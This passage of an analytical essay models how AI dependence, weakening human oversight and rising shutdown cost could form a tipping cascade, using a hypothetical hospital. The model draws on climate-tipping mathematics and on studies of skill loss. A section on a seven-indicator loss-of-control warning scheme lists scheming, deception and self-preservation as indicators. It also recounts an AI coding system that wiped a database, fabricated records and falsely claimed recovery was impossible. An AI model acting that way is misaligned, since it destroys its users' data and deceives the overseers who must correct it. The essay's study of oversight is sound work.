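Klose, Karle and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, turn the algebra into rules. For a positive coupling, where a tipped upstream element pushes the downstream one towards tipping, there are three:

- **Facilitated tipping:** a tipped upstream element lowers the downstream threshold.
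- **Impeded tipping:** an intact upstream element raises the downstream threshold.
- **Back-tipping:** an intact upstream element can pull a tipped downstream element back to its original state, if the coupling is strong and the downstream forcing low.

A negative coupling swaps the roles of "tipped" and "intact".

Klose and colleagues write the coupling as d·x₁, which is zero halfway between the two states, so when d is positive, an intact upstream element at −1 raises the next element's threshold. This is why the second rule seems to contradict the worked example, in which an intact first element at −1 had no effect. With d = 0.2, an element that tips at 0.385 in isolation tips at 0.585 if its upstream neighbour is intact at −1, and at 0.185 if the neighbour has tipped to +1. With d = 0.5, an intact neighbour would restore a tipped element at any forcing below 0.115.

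Either form can describe the same system once the forcing is adjusted to match, but "earlier" is relative to a different baseline in each. The baseline is an isolated element in one form and, in the other, the same coupled element while everything upstream is still in its present state.

The choice of baseline for measuring influence can reverse a conclusion. Klose and colleagues conclude that Greenland and the Atlantic circulation might both tip before reaching the thresholds they would have in isolation, partly because an intact circulation pushes Greenland towards tipping in their equations. Wunderling and colleagues measure influence from the intact state, so the circulation affects Greenland only as the circulation weakens, and Greenland's threshold tends to rise. Their baseline suits thresholds that researchers estimated with today's circulation in place. It also suits AI, because the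 practical question is what further erosion of oversight would do, and nobody can observe a hospital where oversight has no effect on shutdown cost.

### Cascades that skip an element

Brummitt and colleagues studied a chain of three elements and found that a cascading collapse can "hop" over the middle one. The middle element moves far enough to tip the third without crossing its own threshold.

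In a numerical case from the same track, both links have strength 0.2 and the middle element's forcing is held at 0.1, outside the synchronising window. When the first element tips, the middle one shifts from about −0.92 to −0.77 and stops there. That shift lowers the third element's effective threshold from 0.377 to 0.362. If the third element's forcing lies between those values, it tips even though the middle one has not. This range is less than a tenth as wide as the window for a direct domino effect, so a hop over the middle element requires a third element that was already close to tipping.

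In the AI chain, the middle element would be oversight. A hospital might find that its radiologists have become slower but are still competent. If its shutdown cost were already close to a threshold, that slight decline could push the cost past it, so a cascade could pass through oversight even when oversight itself measured as safe.

Evidence for hopping in human affairs is thin. Brummitt and colleagues looked for it in the Arab Spring, using the dates when protests began and rankings of where each country's Facebook users had the most foreign friends. They found ten triples of countries that fit the pattern, such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, where protests began in the first country, then the third, and later or never in the second. The network had more such triples than 93.3% of versions with randomly shuffled dates, which falls short of the usual 95% standard. The friendship data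 also came from 2012, after the protests had begun, and a direct link from the first country to the third would explain the pattern just as well. Brummitt and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial, but *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* presents the Arab Spring as an example of hopping without that qualification.

### A loop whose parts have no thresholds

So far, each element has had its own tipping point. Nobody has shown that dependence, oversight capacity or shutdown cost has one, so it matters what a loop can do when none of its elements has a tipping point.

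Let D stand for dependence, L for the loss of oversight capacity and S for shutdown cost, each measured as a change from its starting level. Left alone, each change fades at rate 1. Each link has strength k, and f is a constant push on dependence:

dD/dt = −D + kS + f

dL/dt = −L + kD

dS/dt = −S + kL

None of these variables can tip on its own. A constant push moves a variable by a proportionate amount, and the variable returns when the push ends. Using the loss of oversight as a variable, rather than oversight capacity, keeps the signs of all the couplings positive. If the equations used oversight capacity, dependence would lower capacity and capacity would lower shutdown cost, and the two minus signs would cancel around the loop.

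A push of f raises dependence by f. This increases the loss of oversight by kf, which raises shutdown cost by k²f, which in turn raises dependence by another k³f. The product of the three links, g = k³, is the loop gain. Later rounds add g²f, then g³f, and so on, and the total rise in dependence settles at f/(1 − g). In the earlier example, where a push grew from 10 units to 20, the loop gain was 0.5.

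With k = 0.8, the loop gain is 0.512 and dependence settles at 2.05f, about double its value without the loop. A disturbance that raises all three variables equally also lasts five times as long, because it fades at rate 1 − k = 0.2 instead of 1.

| Link strength k | Loop gain g | Final response to a push | Slowest recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.14 times | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 2.05 times | 0.2 |
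| 0.9 | 0.729 | 3.69 times | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.857 | 7.01 times | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 1 | no limit | 0 |

The loop gain is the product of the link strengths, so one weak link can keep it low. Two links of strength 1.5 and a third of 0.2 give a gain of 0.45. Halving the strength of any link halves the gain, so a hospital that can do little to reduce its dependence might get the same benefit from a tested fallback that reduces the effect of weak oversight on shutdown cost.

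When its gain is below 1, this loop has no tipping point in f, however large the push. Rising AI capability could therefore push dependence up for decades without tipping such a loop. It could destabilise the loop only by strengthening the links until the gain reached 1. Anyone who argues that capability will push society past a threshold has to specify whether it pushes dependence up or strengthens the links.

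The formula f/(1 − g) also needs care when g is close to 1. If g is somewhere between 0.8 and 0.95, the response is between 5 and 20 times the push, which looks like extreme sensitivity. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, criticise a similar inference about global warming. They argue that it treats a nonlinear system as linear, and that a small disturbance can produce a large response only at or near a tipping point. A calculated multiplier of 20 is therefore a reason to check how the links behave under large changes before treating it as a forecast.

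### Why a lasting second state needs saturation

At k = 1.1, the three equations describe growth of about 10% per unit of time that continues forever, with no second state in which the loop could settle. A real hospital cannot hand over more than all of its scans, so the response has to level off at some point. This saturation stops the runaway growth and lets the loop settle in a new stable state.

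Angeli and Sontag's *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems* gives a graphical test for loops of this kind. An analyst cuts the loop at one point, feeds in a fixed value, and records the value that comes back after everything has settled. Repeating this for different inputs gives a curve of the returned value against the value fed in. The complete loop can rest wherever the curve crosses the diagonal, because the two values are equal there. A resting state is stable if the curve's slope at the crossing, which is the loop gain at that point, is below 1, and unstable if it is above 1. Angeli and Sontag stress that a reinforcing loop is necessary for several resting states but doesn't guarantee them.

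To see the test at work, set the first two links to 1 and replace the link from shutdown cost to dependence with 2.5S²/(1 + S²). This term barely responds to small values of S, rises steeply in the middle, and can never exceed 2.5. The loop rests where

D = f + 2.5D²/(1 + D²)

With no push, the solutions are D = 0, 0.5 and 2, where the slopes are 0, 1.6 and 0.4 respectively. The solutions at 0 and 2 are stable, and the one at 0.5 is the unstable threshold between them.

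As f rises from zero, dependence climbs slowly to about 0.22. When f passes 0.105, the lower state disappears and dependence jumps to about 2.16. Returning f to zero brings dependence down only to 2. To restore the lower state, f would have to fall to −0.275. The loop now has a tipping point and hysteresis, although each of its three variables still has a single resting value for any fixed input.

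The gain at the lower state rises as the push nears the threshold. It is zero with no push, only about 0.3 halfway to the threshold, and 1 at the threshold. A low gain today would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and the gain is also difficult to estimate.

Saturation alone does not produce a jump or hysteresis. The term AS/(1 + S) also levels off, but unlike the curved term it responds to small values straight away. With this term instead and no push, dependence stays at zero until A reaches 1 and then rises smoothly, to 0.1 at A = 1.1 and 0.5 at A = 1.5. Lowering A retraces the same path.

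Wilhelm (2009), in *The smallest chemical reaction system with bistability*, reaches the same conclusion by finding the simplest set of chemical reactions that has two stable states. The set has two reacting substances and four reactions. Two reactions form the reinforcing loop, a third filters out small stimuli so that the "off" state is stable, and the fourth prevents runaway growth. Without the fourth, the "off" state is the only stable state. Wilhelm argues that any system with two stable states needs all three features, and that earlier work had overlooked the last.

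In the hospital, filtering would mean that managers ignore small rises in shutdown cost and start to build around the system only when leaving it looks very difficult. Saturation would occur when little work remained to hand over to the system. Both are plausible, but there is no evidence for either yet. If managers instead responded in proportion to shutdown cost from the start, the same three links would produce a steady drift.

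### Couplings that delay or prevent tipping

Coupling can protect an element from tipping if one of the links is reversed. Suppose two identical elements are under a shared forcing, and the first pushes the second at strength 0.2 as before, but the second now restrains the first at the same strength, as a weakened Atlantic circulation restrains the melting of Greenland. The second element tips at a forcing of 0.361, about 6% below its uncoupled threshold. The first tips at 0.61, almost 60% above its own, so it would not tip if the forcing peaked at 0.5. Wunderling and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gaucherel and Moron, which found that this pair of links between Greenland and the ocean might help to stabilise the climate.

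A loop is negative overall if an odd number of its links are negative. It then counteracts the original push, and the response settles at f/(1 + g). With a gain of 0.512, dependence ends up about a third lower than it would without the loop. The proposed AI loop would become negative if high shutdown costs led managers to hire radiologists and test fallbacks. Reinforcing and restraining reactions could both occur in the same hospital. If the reinforcing route had a gain of 0.5 and the restraining one a gain of 0.3, a push on dependence would grow by a quarter, whereas the reinforcing route alone would double it.

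Restraining loops can also be much stronger before they become unstable. *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems* (2007) describes a test under which a three-variable loop with a negative net sign stays stable up to a gain of 8, whereas the reinforcing loop in the table loses stability at 1. Past its limit, a restraining loop tends to oscillate. *A passivity-based approach to stability of spatially distributed systems* notes that a loop with a positive net effect has no stable oscillations, whereas negative feedback can produce them. Klose and colleagues likewise found lasting oscillations when two tipping elements had strong links of opposite sign. A hospital might show a mild version of this, hiring after every bad outage and cutting posts again once people forget it.

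Ritchie and colleagues model an upstream element that affects a downstream element only while the upstream one is changing. The downstream element can then pass its threshold briefly and recover, depending on the relative speeds of the two elements.

### When coupling means earlier

The claim that coupling brings tipping forward holds only under certain conditions, and each of them can fail.

| Condition | Tipping comes earlier if | It doesn't if |
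|---|---|---|
| Position | the element receives an influence from another | it stands at the head of a one-way chain |
| Sign | change upstream pushes the element towards its threshold | change upstream pulls it back, or the loop's net sign is negative |
| Strength | the push covers the remaining distance to the threshold | the link is too weak or the threshold too far away |
| Duration | the push lasts long enough for the element to respond | the push fades first |
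| Event of interest | it is the fall of an element that would have held out alone | it is a complete collapse of elements that would have tipped together anyway |
| Loop without tipping elements | the gain reaches 1, with filtering below and saturation above | the gain stays below 1, or the response rises smoothly |

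## How coupling changes timing and warning

A claim that coupling makes tipping come "earlier" can mean that an element tips at a lower level of forcing, on an earlier date, or with less warning. An effective threshold gives only the level of forcing, and the date also depends on how fast the forcing rises. Two identical elements with links of 0.2 in both directions tip at a forcing of 0.344, compared with 0.385 without coupling. If the forcing rises by 0.01 a year, coupling brings the date forward by about four years. If it rises by 0.1 a year, the difference is about five months. If it stops rising at 0.36, only the coupled pair tips.

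Warning is the time between the first reliable sign of trouble and the point of no return. Coupling can shorten it without changing when the point of no return arrives. Suppose two hospitals both become unable to do without their AI scan reader in 2032. In one, the shutdown cost climbs for six years, and every annual review records the rise. In the other, the shutdown cost stays flat until 2032 and then climbs within two months because something else in the hospital has failed.

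### Three speeds and seven orders of events

Ritchie and colleagues study a pair of tipping elements with one-way coupling, tracking how fast the forcing changes and how fast the upstream and downstream elements respond. They call a cascade accelerating if the downstream element is much faster than the upstream one, and decelerating if it is much slower. The Greenland ice sheet and the much faster Atlantic circulation would form an accelerating cascade.

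In this scheme, an element starts to tip when the forcing on it crosses its threshold, and finishes when it gets close to its new resting state. That allows seven sequences, two of which need a particular ratio of speeds:

| Sequence | Accelerating cascade | Decelerating cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Only the upstream element tips | possible | possible |
| Upstream finishes before downstream starts | possible | possible |
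| Upstream starts first and finishes first, with an overlap | possible | possible |
| Downstream starts first and finishes first, with an overlap | possible | possible |
| Downstream finishes before upstream starts | possible | possible |
| Downstream starts and finishes while upstream is tipping | possible | impossible |
| Upstream starts and finishes while downstream is tipping | impossible | possible |

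In Ritchie and colleagues' main example, the downstream element responds 20 times faster than the upstream element, and the forcing changes 20 times more slowly. They strengthen the link between the two elements step by step. At first, only the upstream element tips. Over a narrow range of strengths, the downstream element tips afterwards. Over a much wider range, it tips during the upstream transition, so this outcome is common in the model when the downstream element is fast. With very strong links, it tips before the upstream element does.

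### Past the threshold, but still recoverable

Close to its threshold, the ball on the tilting track obeys a simpler equation, once its position and time are rescaled:

dx/dt = x² + μ

Here μ is the amount by which the forcing exceeds the threshold, and it is negative before the threshold. When μ is −0.01, the element rests at x = −0.1. There is also an unstable balance point at +0.1, and an element pushed beyond that runs away. When μ is positive, neither point exists and x always increases, but it increases very slowly near zero, where the resting state used to be. The time needed to pass through the whole slow stretch is

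∫ dx/(x² + μ) = π/√μ

At μ = 0.01 this is about 31 time units, and at μ = 0.0001 it is about 314. *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008) notes that the same inverse square-root law holds for any ordinary threshold of this type, however many variables the system has.

During the slow stretch, people can still rescue the element by reversing the forcing. Suppose the forcing jumps from −0.01 to +0.01 and people can later return it to −0.01. The element recovers if they do so before the element passes +0.1, which takes 15.7 time units. If the forcing had jumped to +0.04, they would have only 4.6 units. If it had jumped to +0.01 but people could push it back to −0.04, they would have 18.9. The point of no return therefore depends on both how far the forcing has risen and how far people can lower it.

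In *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2016) calculate the window between the "breaking time", when the resting state disappears, and the point of no return, for a forcing that rises at a steady rate V. The window is about 2.338(λV)^(−1/3), where λ describes the curvature of the threshold. With λ = 1, a rate of 0.001 leaves about 23 time units, and a rate eight times as fast halves that. The formula gives the longest possible window because it assumes the forcing can be reversed by as much as necessary; in their equation, the window closes only when x becomes infinite. If people could return the forcing only to −0.01, the window at the slower rate would be about 16.5 units.

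A related rule covers a forcing that rises past the threshold and comes back smoothly. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) relates the size of a safe overshoot to its duration. If the forcing exceeds the threshold by at most M and stays above it for a time D, the element recovers when

σMD² < 16

where σ depends on the system. For the equation above, σ is 4, so an overshoot that peaks at 0.01 is safe if it lasts less than 20 time units, and one that peaks at 0.04 must end within 10. The rule is for small, slow overshoots. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the permitted time shrinks faster as overshoots get larger. Quadrupling a large overshoot can cut the safe duration to nearly a quarter, where the simple rule would predict a half.

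### Why a fast element leaves less time

These windows are measured in the element's own time units, so 15.7 units is well over a year if the unit is a month and about two weeks if it is a day. The time for a rescue can therefore shrink by a factor of 30 without any change in the threshold.

*A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the overshoot rule to a slow element that pushes a fast one. In its examples, a weak link never takes the fast element past its threshold, a stronger link takes it past temporarily before it recovers, and a still stronger link tips it. When the push depends on the slow element's state, the paper's criterion implies that the safe excess over the threshold shrinks in proportion to the ratio of speeds. If the fast element becomes ten times faster relative to the slow one, the push can safely exceed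 the threshold by only about a tenth as much, because the same push now lasts ten times longer relative to the fast element's response time.

A slow downstream element is partly protected if the link acts only during the upstream transition, because the push may end before the element has moved far. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that meltwater from Greenland affects the Atlantic circulation in roughly this way, since the flow of fresh water depends on how fast the ice is melting and stops when the melting stops. But the circulation changes faster than the ice sheet, so it gets less of this protection.

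### Slower recovery as a warning sign

An element close to its threshold recovers slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. On the tilted track, the hollow gets shallower as the tilt increases, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a knock. If small random knocks keep coming, the ball wanders further from its resting place, and each reading of its position is more like the last. Analysts look for these two effects, which they call higher variance and higher autocorrelation.

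The equation for the track gives the size of each effect:

| Tilt (threshold 0.385) | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance, relative to a level track | Correlation between readings one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

In the hospital, the disturbance might be a week of staff sickness, and the measure might be the number of scans waiting for a report. If the queue used to return to normal in three days and now takes three weeks, the department has lost resilience, even if the average queue is no longer than before.

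These signs can mislead. The hospital's queue might vary more just because sickness has become more common. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) discusses the limits of the usual signals and other explanations for them. The signs can also come too late to be useful when the forcing changes fast, as Radhakrishnan, Pavithran and colleagues (2025) found in *Early warnings are too late when parameters change rapidly*.

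### A test of warnings in a cascade

*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slower recovery can predict tipping within a fixed period. It used simulated elements with a threshold at a forcing of 2 and added random noise.

Their predictor estimates the recovery rate from the autocorrelation of recent data. It then fits a straight line to the square of that rate, which falls steadily towards zero if the forcing is rising steadily towards a threshold. It extends the line to the end of the prediction period and raises an alarm if the value there is below a chosen level. A cautious user can set this level high and accept more false alarms.

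Ashwin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a single element, in which the forcing levelled off at either 1, which is safe, or 3, which causes tipping. For each combination of prediction time and prediction period, they took the first 100 runs that tipped within the period and the first 100 that did not. They scored the predictor by the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. This area is the probability that the predictor gives a stronger warning for a randomly chosen run that tips than for a randomly chosen one that does not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

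The predictor did well when the threshold was near and the prediction period was short. Its skill fell quickly at longer range, even though the simulated element met the method's assumptions. It did much worse when the forcing rose to a peak of 1.5 or 2.5 and then fell, because a straight line cannot show that the forcing is about to reverse.

They then added a downstream element that responds 20 times faster than the upstream one. The upstream element now tipped in every run, and only the strength of the link varied. In the first of two experiments, the push grew in proportion to the upstream element's movement. Depending on the link's strength, about half of the downstream elements tipped, and they did so after the upstream one. The predictor still had some skill, though less than for the single element. In the second experiment, the push acted only during the upstream transition, and the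 downstream element tipped during that transition. The predictor did no better than chance until the transition was under way.

The failure occurs because, in the second experiment's equations, the push on the downstream element is exactly zero until the upstream element is about a third of the way through its transition. Until then, a downstream element that is about to collapse behaves the same as one that will survive, apart from noise, so neither more data from the downstream element nor better statistics could tell them apart. Any warning has to fit within the upstream transition, however many years the original forcing took to build up.

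The result has limits. The upstream element gave usable warning of its own tipping, so someone watching it who knew the strength of the link could foresee the second collapse. The complete loss of skill also depends on the push being absent beforehand, whereas a link that acts gradually would leave some trace. Both this study and that of Ritchie and colleagues cover only one-way links, but the proposed AI chain is a loop. Ritchie and colleagues expect a little feedback to make little difference, but strong feedback could change the behaviour a great deal.

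### Assumed speeds for the hospital

Nobody has measured how fast dependence, oversight capacity or shutdown cost responds to a push. To show what difference the speeds would make, this example assumes that oversight and shutdown cost each have a tipping point, with a time unit of three months for oversight and one week for shutdown cost. It also assumes that each has gone 0.01 past its threshold and that the hospital can bring the forcing back to −0.01.

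The window of 15.7 units is then almost four years for oversight and 16 weeks for shutdown cost. If the hospital needs a year to recruit and train radiologists, they would be ready in time for oversight but too late for shutdown cost. A standing contract with a neighbouring hospital that can take over the scans within a week would be in time for both.

Shutdown cost might instead be the slow variable, because it depends on buildings, contracts and shift patterns, while oversight could collapse in weeks if a few experienced people resigned together. The cascade would then decelerate, and the hospital could have years after the first collapse to stop the second. Both assumptions are plausible for the same hospital, so a general claim that AI cascades leave little time needs evidence about how fast the variables change as well as how they are linked.

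The amount of warning would depend on how weaker oversight raises the cost of shutdown. If the cost depends on how many competent radiologists remain, it rises as they leave, and annual reviews could track it. If the cost comes mainly from the disruption of their leaving, such as failed handovers and undocumented fixes that nobody else knows, most of the increase comes during the exodus. An annual review held on a fixed date would have only a one in six chance of falling within a two-month exodus.

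### When the power to respond is also declining

In the overshoot calculations, people keep the same power to reverse the forcing throughout. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes cases in which that power declines. It defines a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat weakens an actor's ability to respond to that threat. Its main example is a city where organised criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, so that each success makes the next one easier.

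The essay divides the ability to respond into three parts: noticing a problem and working out what to do, carrying out the response, and getting people to act together. A hospital could lose any of these separately. Its radiologists might no longer notice the AI system's errors. They might notice the errors, but the hospital might have nobody to read the scans instead. Or it might have enough staff, but the managers of several departments might not be able to agree on a shutdown.

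*Disempowerment spirals* argues that the point of no return typically comes well before an actor is wiped out or loses all its power. People may still have considerable power then, but less than they need to contain the problem. The essay therefore distinguishes the harm from the period when people can still prevent it, and recommends spending more effort on noticing and containing problems early and less on studying how they end.

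The ball on the track behaves in the same way. If people can tilt the track back to −0.2 at most, the point of no return is x = 0.21, less than halfway from where the ball began to tip to where it will settle. If the ball's movement also weakens them, so that they can manage only −0.1, the point of no return shifts to about 0.10, moving towards the ball as the ball moves towards it. In the proposed AI loop, oversight is similarly both one of the variables that may tip and part of what people would use to stop the tipping.

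The essay supports its general claim with analogies, including HIV, cults, burnout and failing companies, and acknowledges that it lacks a tight argument for extending the pattern to most existential risks. Some of its examples end in recovery when help comes from outside. A doctor can treat a patient whose burnout has left them unable to seek help, and a neighbouring hospital can lend radiologists. The analogy is stronger for a whole society, where no neighbouring hospital can help if they have all made the same choices.

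### The seven-indicator warning system

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies used during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. They drew up their list from four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, along with interviews and two simulated crises. It has seven indicators:

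- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what people have allowed
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training
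- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour after release

Warning levels run from 0 (no sign of any indicator) to 5 (control mechanisms have failed and harm is widespread). Level 1 covers evidence seen only in research, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use.

The scheme counts indicators that appear together. Two or more in the same system or context is one of the criteria for Level 3, and three or more in a single case is one for Level 4. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not estimate whether one indicator makes another more likely, or whether two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. They come closest when they discuss a coding system that wiped a company's database, then generated more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely reported that recovery was impossible. They interpret the fake records and the false report as deception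 to avoid correction.

The same case shows why the count is hard to interpret. They describe the incident as isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2, yet they assign it three indicators, which is a criterion for Level 4. Because the definitions overlap, a single act of concealment can count as deception, scheming and self-preservation at once, so three indicators from one act are not evidence of three interacting processes.

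A ladder of levels is most useful if a system stays at each level long enough for people to respond. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at critical levels there may be too little time to intervene after detection. They recommend continuous monitoring after release, which would help more than occasional tests in a fast transition. They do not report how often a rise in level would have predicted a serious incident or been a false alarm, so the ladder has no measured predictive skill of the kind that Ashwin and colleagues calculated.

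The larger gap for the proposed cascade is that all seven indicators describe how AI systems behave. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system that has done nothing to resist them, but no indicator measures it. An AI system that reads a hospital's scans could work exactly as intended for ten years while the last radiologist who could replace it retired, and the hospital would remain at Level 0.

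## From growing dependence to weaker oversight

In the first link of the proposed loop, growing dependence weakens oversight capacity. In the hypothetical hospital, this could happen in three ways. Radiologists who seldom read scans may lose the skill to recognise a wrong report. The AI system may produce more reports than the remaining staff have time to check. Or, after a long run of correct reports, staff may come to see checking as a waste of time, even if they could still do it well.

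A manager could restore review time within weeks by slowing the system down or borrowing staff, but a lost skill may take years to rebuild. A few planted errors might be enough to correct misplaced trust, by showing staff what they are missing.

Most of the field evidence comes from software, where every change leaves a record. A developer proposes a change as a "pull request", and colleagues or AI systems comment on it, approve it or send it back. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now attribute at least 75% of their new code to AI. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks that colleagues are losing the will to take ownership of what the models produce. This is one insider's view, so it doesn't establish how common the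 problem is.

Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, with no significant gain in speed on average. This supports the first route only for learners, because it shows skills failing to form rather than an expert's skills fading.

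### A model of fading skills

Park, Kim and Han's *The enrichment paradox* is the most explicit model of skill loss. It has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI, and K is the capability of the AI. In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do themselves, and forget at rate β as they delegate. The small number ε lets them relearn a skill from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and when others delegate too. D̄ is the average delegation across the population, and γ and δ set the strength of these two motives.

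For any K below 1, the equations have two stable states. In the autonomous state, people are fully capable and delegate nothing. In the dependent state, they delegate everything and have no capability left. Between the two lies an unstable balance point, which works like the hump on the tilting track. Its position depends on K. With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), it is roughly here:

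| AI capability K | Human capability at the balance point | Delegation at the balance point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

As the AI improves, the balance point moves towards the autonomous state, so a smaller disturbance is enough to push a capable population out of that state. The autonomous state becomes unstable only when K reaches 1.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

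Park, Kim and Han nevertheless report a critical threshold near K = 0.85, beyond which human capability collapses abruptly. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random noise, at 50 values of K between 0.50 and 0.99. They ran the simulation 50 times at each value, averaged the final capability, and defined the threshold as the value of K at which that average changed most steeply. But even a smoothly falling curve has a steepest point, so this method would yield a threshold whether or not one existed.

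The result also depends on where the simulated people start, which is at a capability of about 0.8 with about 10% of tasks delegated. With the baseline values and no noise, this population returns to autonomy at K = 0.70 but becomes dependent at K = 0.80. A population that starts at 0.95, with 2% delegated, stays autonomous at both K = 0.85 and K = 0.90. A figure of 0.85 therefore applies to one starting population and one set of parameters, and isn't a level of AI capability that is dangerous for everybody.

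Park, Kim and Han use average benchmark scores as K, which gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.94 to 0.96 for later models. They conclude that society has entered the region of dependency risk. In their equations, however, a K of 0.95 leaves the autonomous state fragile but still stable, which undermines that conclusion. Using benchmark scores as K also assumes that they lie on the same scale as a person's competence, since the second equation subtracts one from the other.

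The claim that the loss is practically irreversible has a similar weakness. According to the paper's supplement, going from no capability to half takes roughly 2,000 time units, even with all AI removed. Solving the first equation with the same values gives about 92. Losing 95% of a skill at full delegation takes about 100 units, so in this model people relearn about as fast as they forget. The difficult part would be keeping delegation at zero for that long.

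### Calibrations with nothing left to check

The evidence for the forgetting rate β comes from five measured declines, one of them in the paper's own study of data mining:

| Setting | Decline | Period | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Doctors using AI in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Drivers and walkers using satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
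| Pilots of automated aircraft | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |
| Data mining | 33% | 5 sessions | 0.079 per session |

Each rate is calculated as β = −ln(1 − decline)/time. Each calculation uses a single decline over a single period, so the exponential curve fits perfectly by construction. A straight line would pass through the same two points, and only a third measurement could show which shape is right. The rates still show how much the speed of this route might vary, since the monthly rate for colonoscopy is about 40 times the one for flying.

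Park, Kim and Han tested the model more broadly on PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. They fitted 102 results from 15 countries and report that three parameters explain 94.6% of the variation. They used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and the latest scores are from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, so even a perfect fit would be evidence about the internet rather than AI. According to the OECD, average mathematics scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply over a period that included the pandemic. Park, Kim and Han acknowledge that these data cannot establish causation.

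The main model's count of three parameters is probably too low. An equation for how capability changes can't produce a score without a starting value, and each country needs its own. Park, Kim and Han give their simpler rival models 16 to 30 parameters, which fits a range from 15 starting levels with one shared slope to 15 starting levels with 15 slopes. They therefore seem to have counted the starting levels as parameters in the rival models but not in the main one.

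Counted in the same way, it would have about 18 parameters. The paper ranks the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of ln(102), or about 4.6 points, for each parameter. Fifteen more parameters would add 69 points to the model's penalty. The starting scores may also account for much of the good fit. If the gaps between countries are large and lasting, a forecast that repeated each country's first score would also explain most of the variation.

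The PISA 2025 results now make a better test possible. The model could be fitted to the scores up to 2022 and then judged on all the 2025 scores. RRI's *PISA 2025* (2026), from Indonesia's public broadcaster, reports that the country's science score rose from 383 to 389 and its reading score from 359 to 365, but one country's results are not conclusive.

### Practice and freed time

The model's predictions about practice deserve attention even if its threshold does not. In simulations at K = 0.9, final capability was 0.159 with no policy and 0.305 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks unaided. Park, Kim and Han describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it is still well below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. Reaching that level took 40% unaided work. By this model, a hospital that had staff read one scan in five unaided would keep more skill than one that required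 no unaided reading, but it would still lose most of its skill.

Delegation also frees time that people could spend on other skills. Radiologists who no longer sort routine scans might become better at difficult cases, or at auditing the AI system. Park, Kim and Han added a second skill to test this. Total capability rose slightly above its original level when people put all the freed time into the second skill, but both skills collapsed once the AI was good at both. The collapse follows from the assumption that people delegate whatever AI does well, which would not hold if a rule reserved some of the work for people.

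### Trust that spreads between colleagues

People may stop using their skills even if those skills have not declined. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI answer unchecked, or check it first. They form beliefs about the AI from experience. Checking an answer shows them whether it was right, but accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker signal that is biased toward optimism.

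With this learning alone, people still checked 29% of the time in the most dangerous setting, a poor AI on hard tasks. Letting them learn from one another's experiences made their beliefs more alike but hardly changed the average. Checking collapsed only when Biswas added social proof, which makes accepting unchecked answers more attractive when people see colleagues do it. As its strength s rose from 0 to 0.6, checking fell from 29% to 0.2%.

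A simplified version of the theory has a true tipping point. If u is the share of people who accept answers unchecked, the population settles where

u = σ(θ(su − c))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ measures how decisively people pick the better option, and c is the advantage of being careful. Two stable states are possible only if θs is above 4, and then only for a limited range of c. With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, c must be between about 0.26 and 0.34. At c = 0.3, the same group could settle with either 7% or 93% of people accepting answers unchecked.

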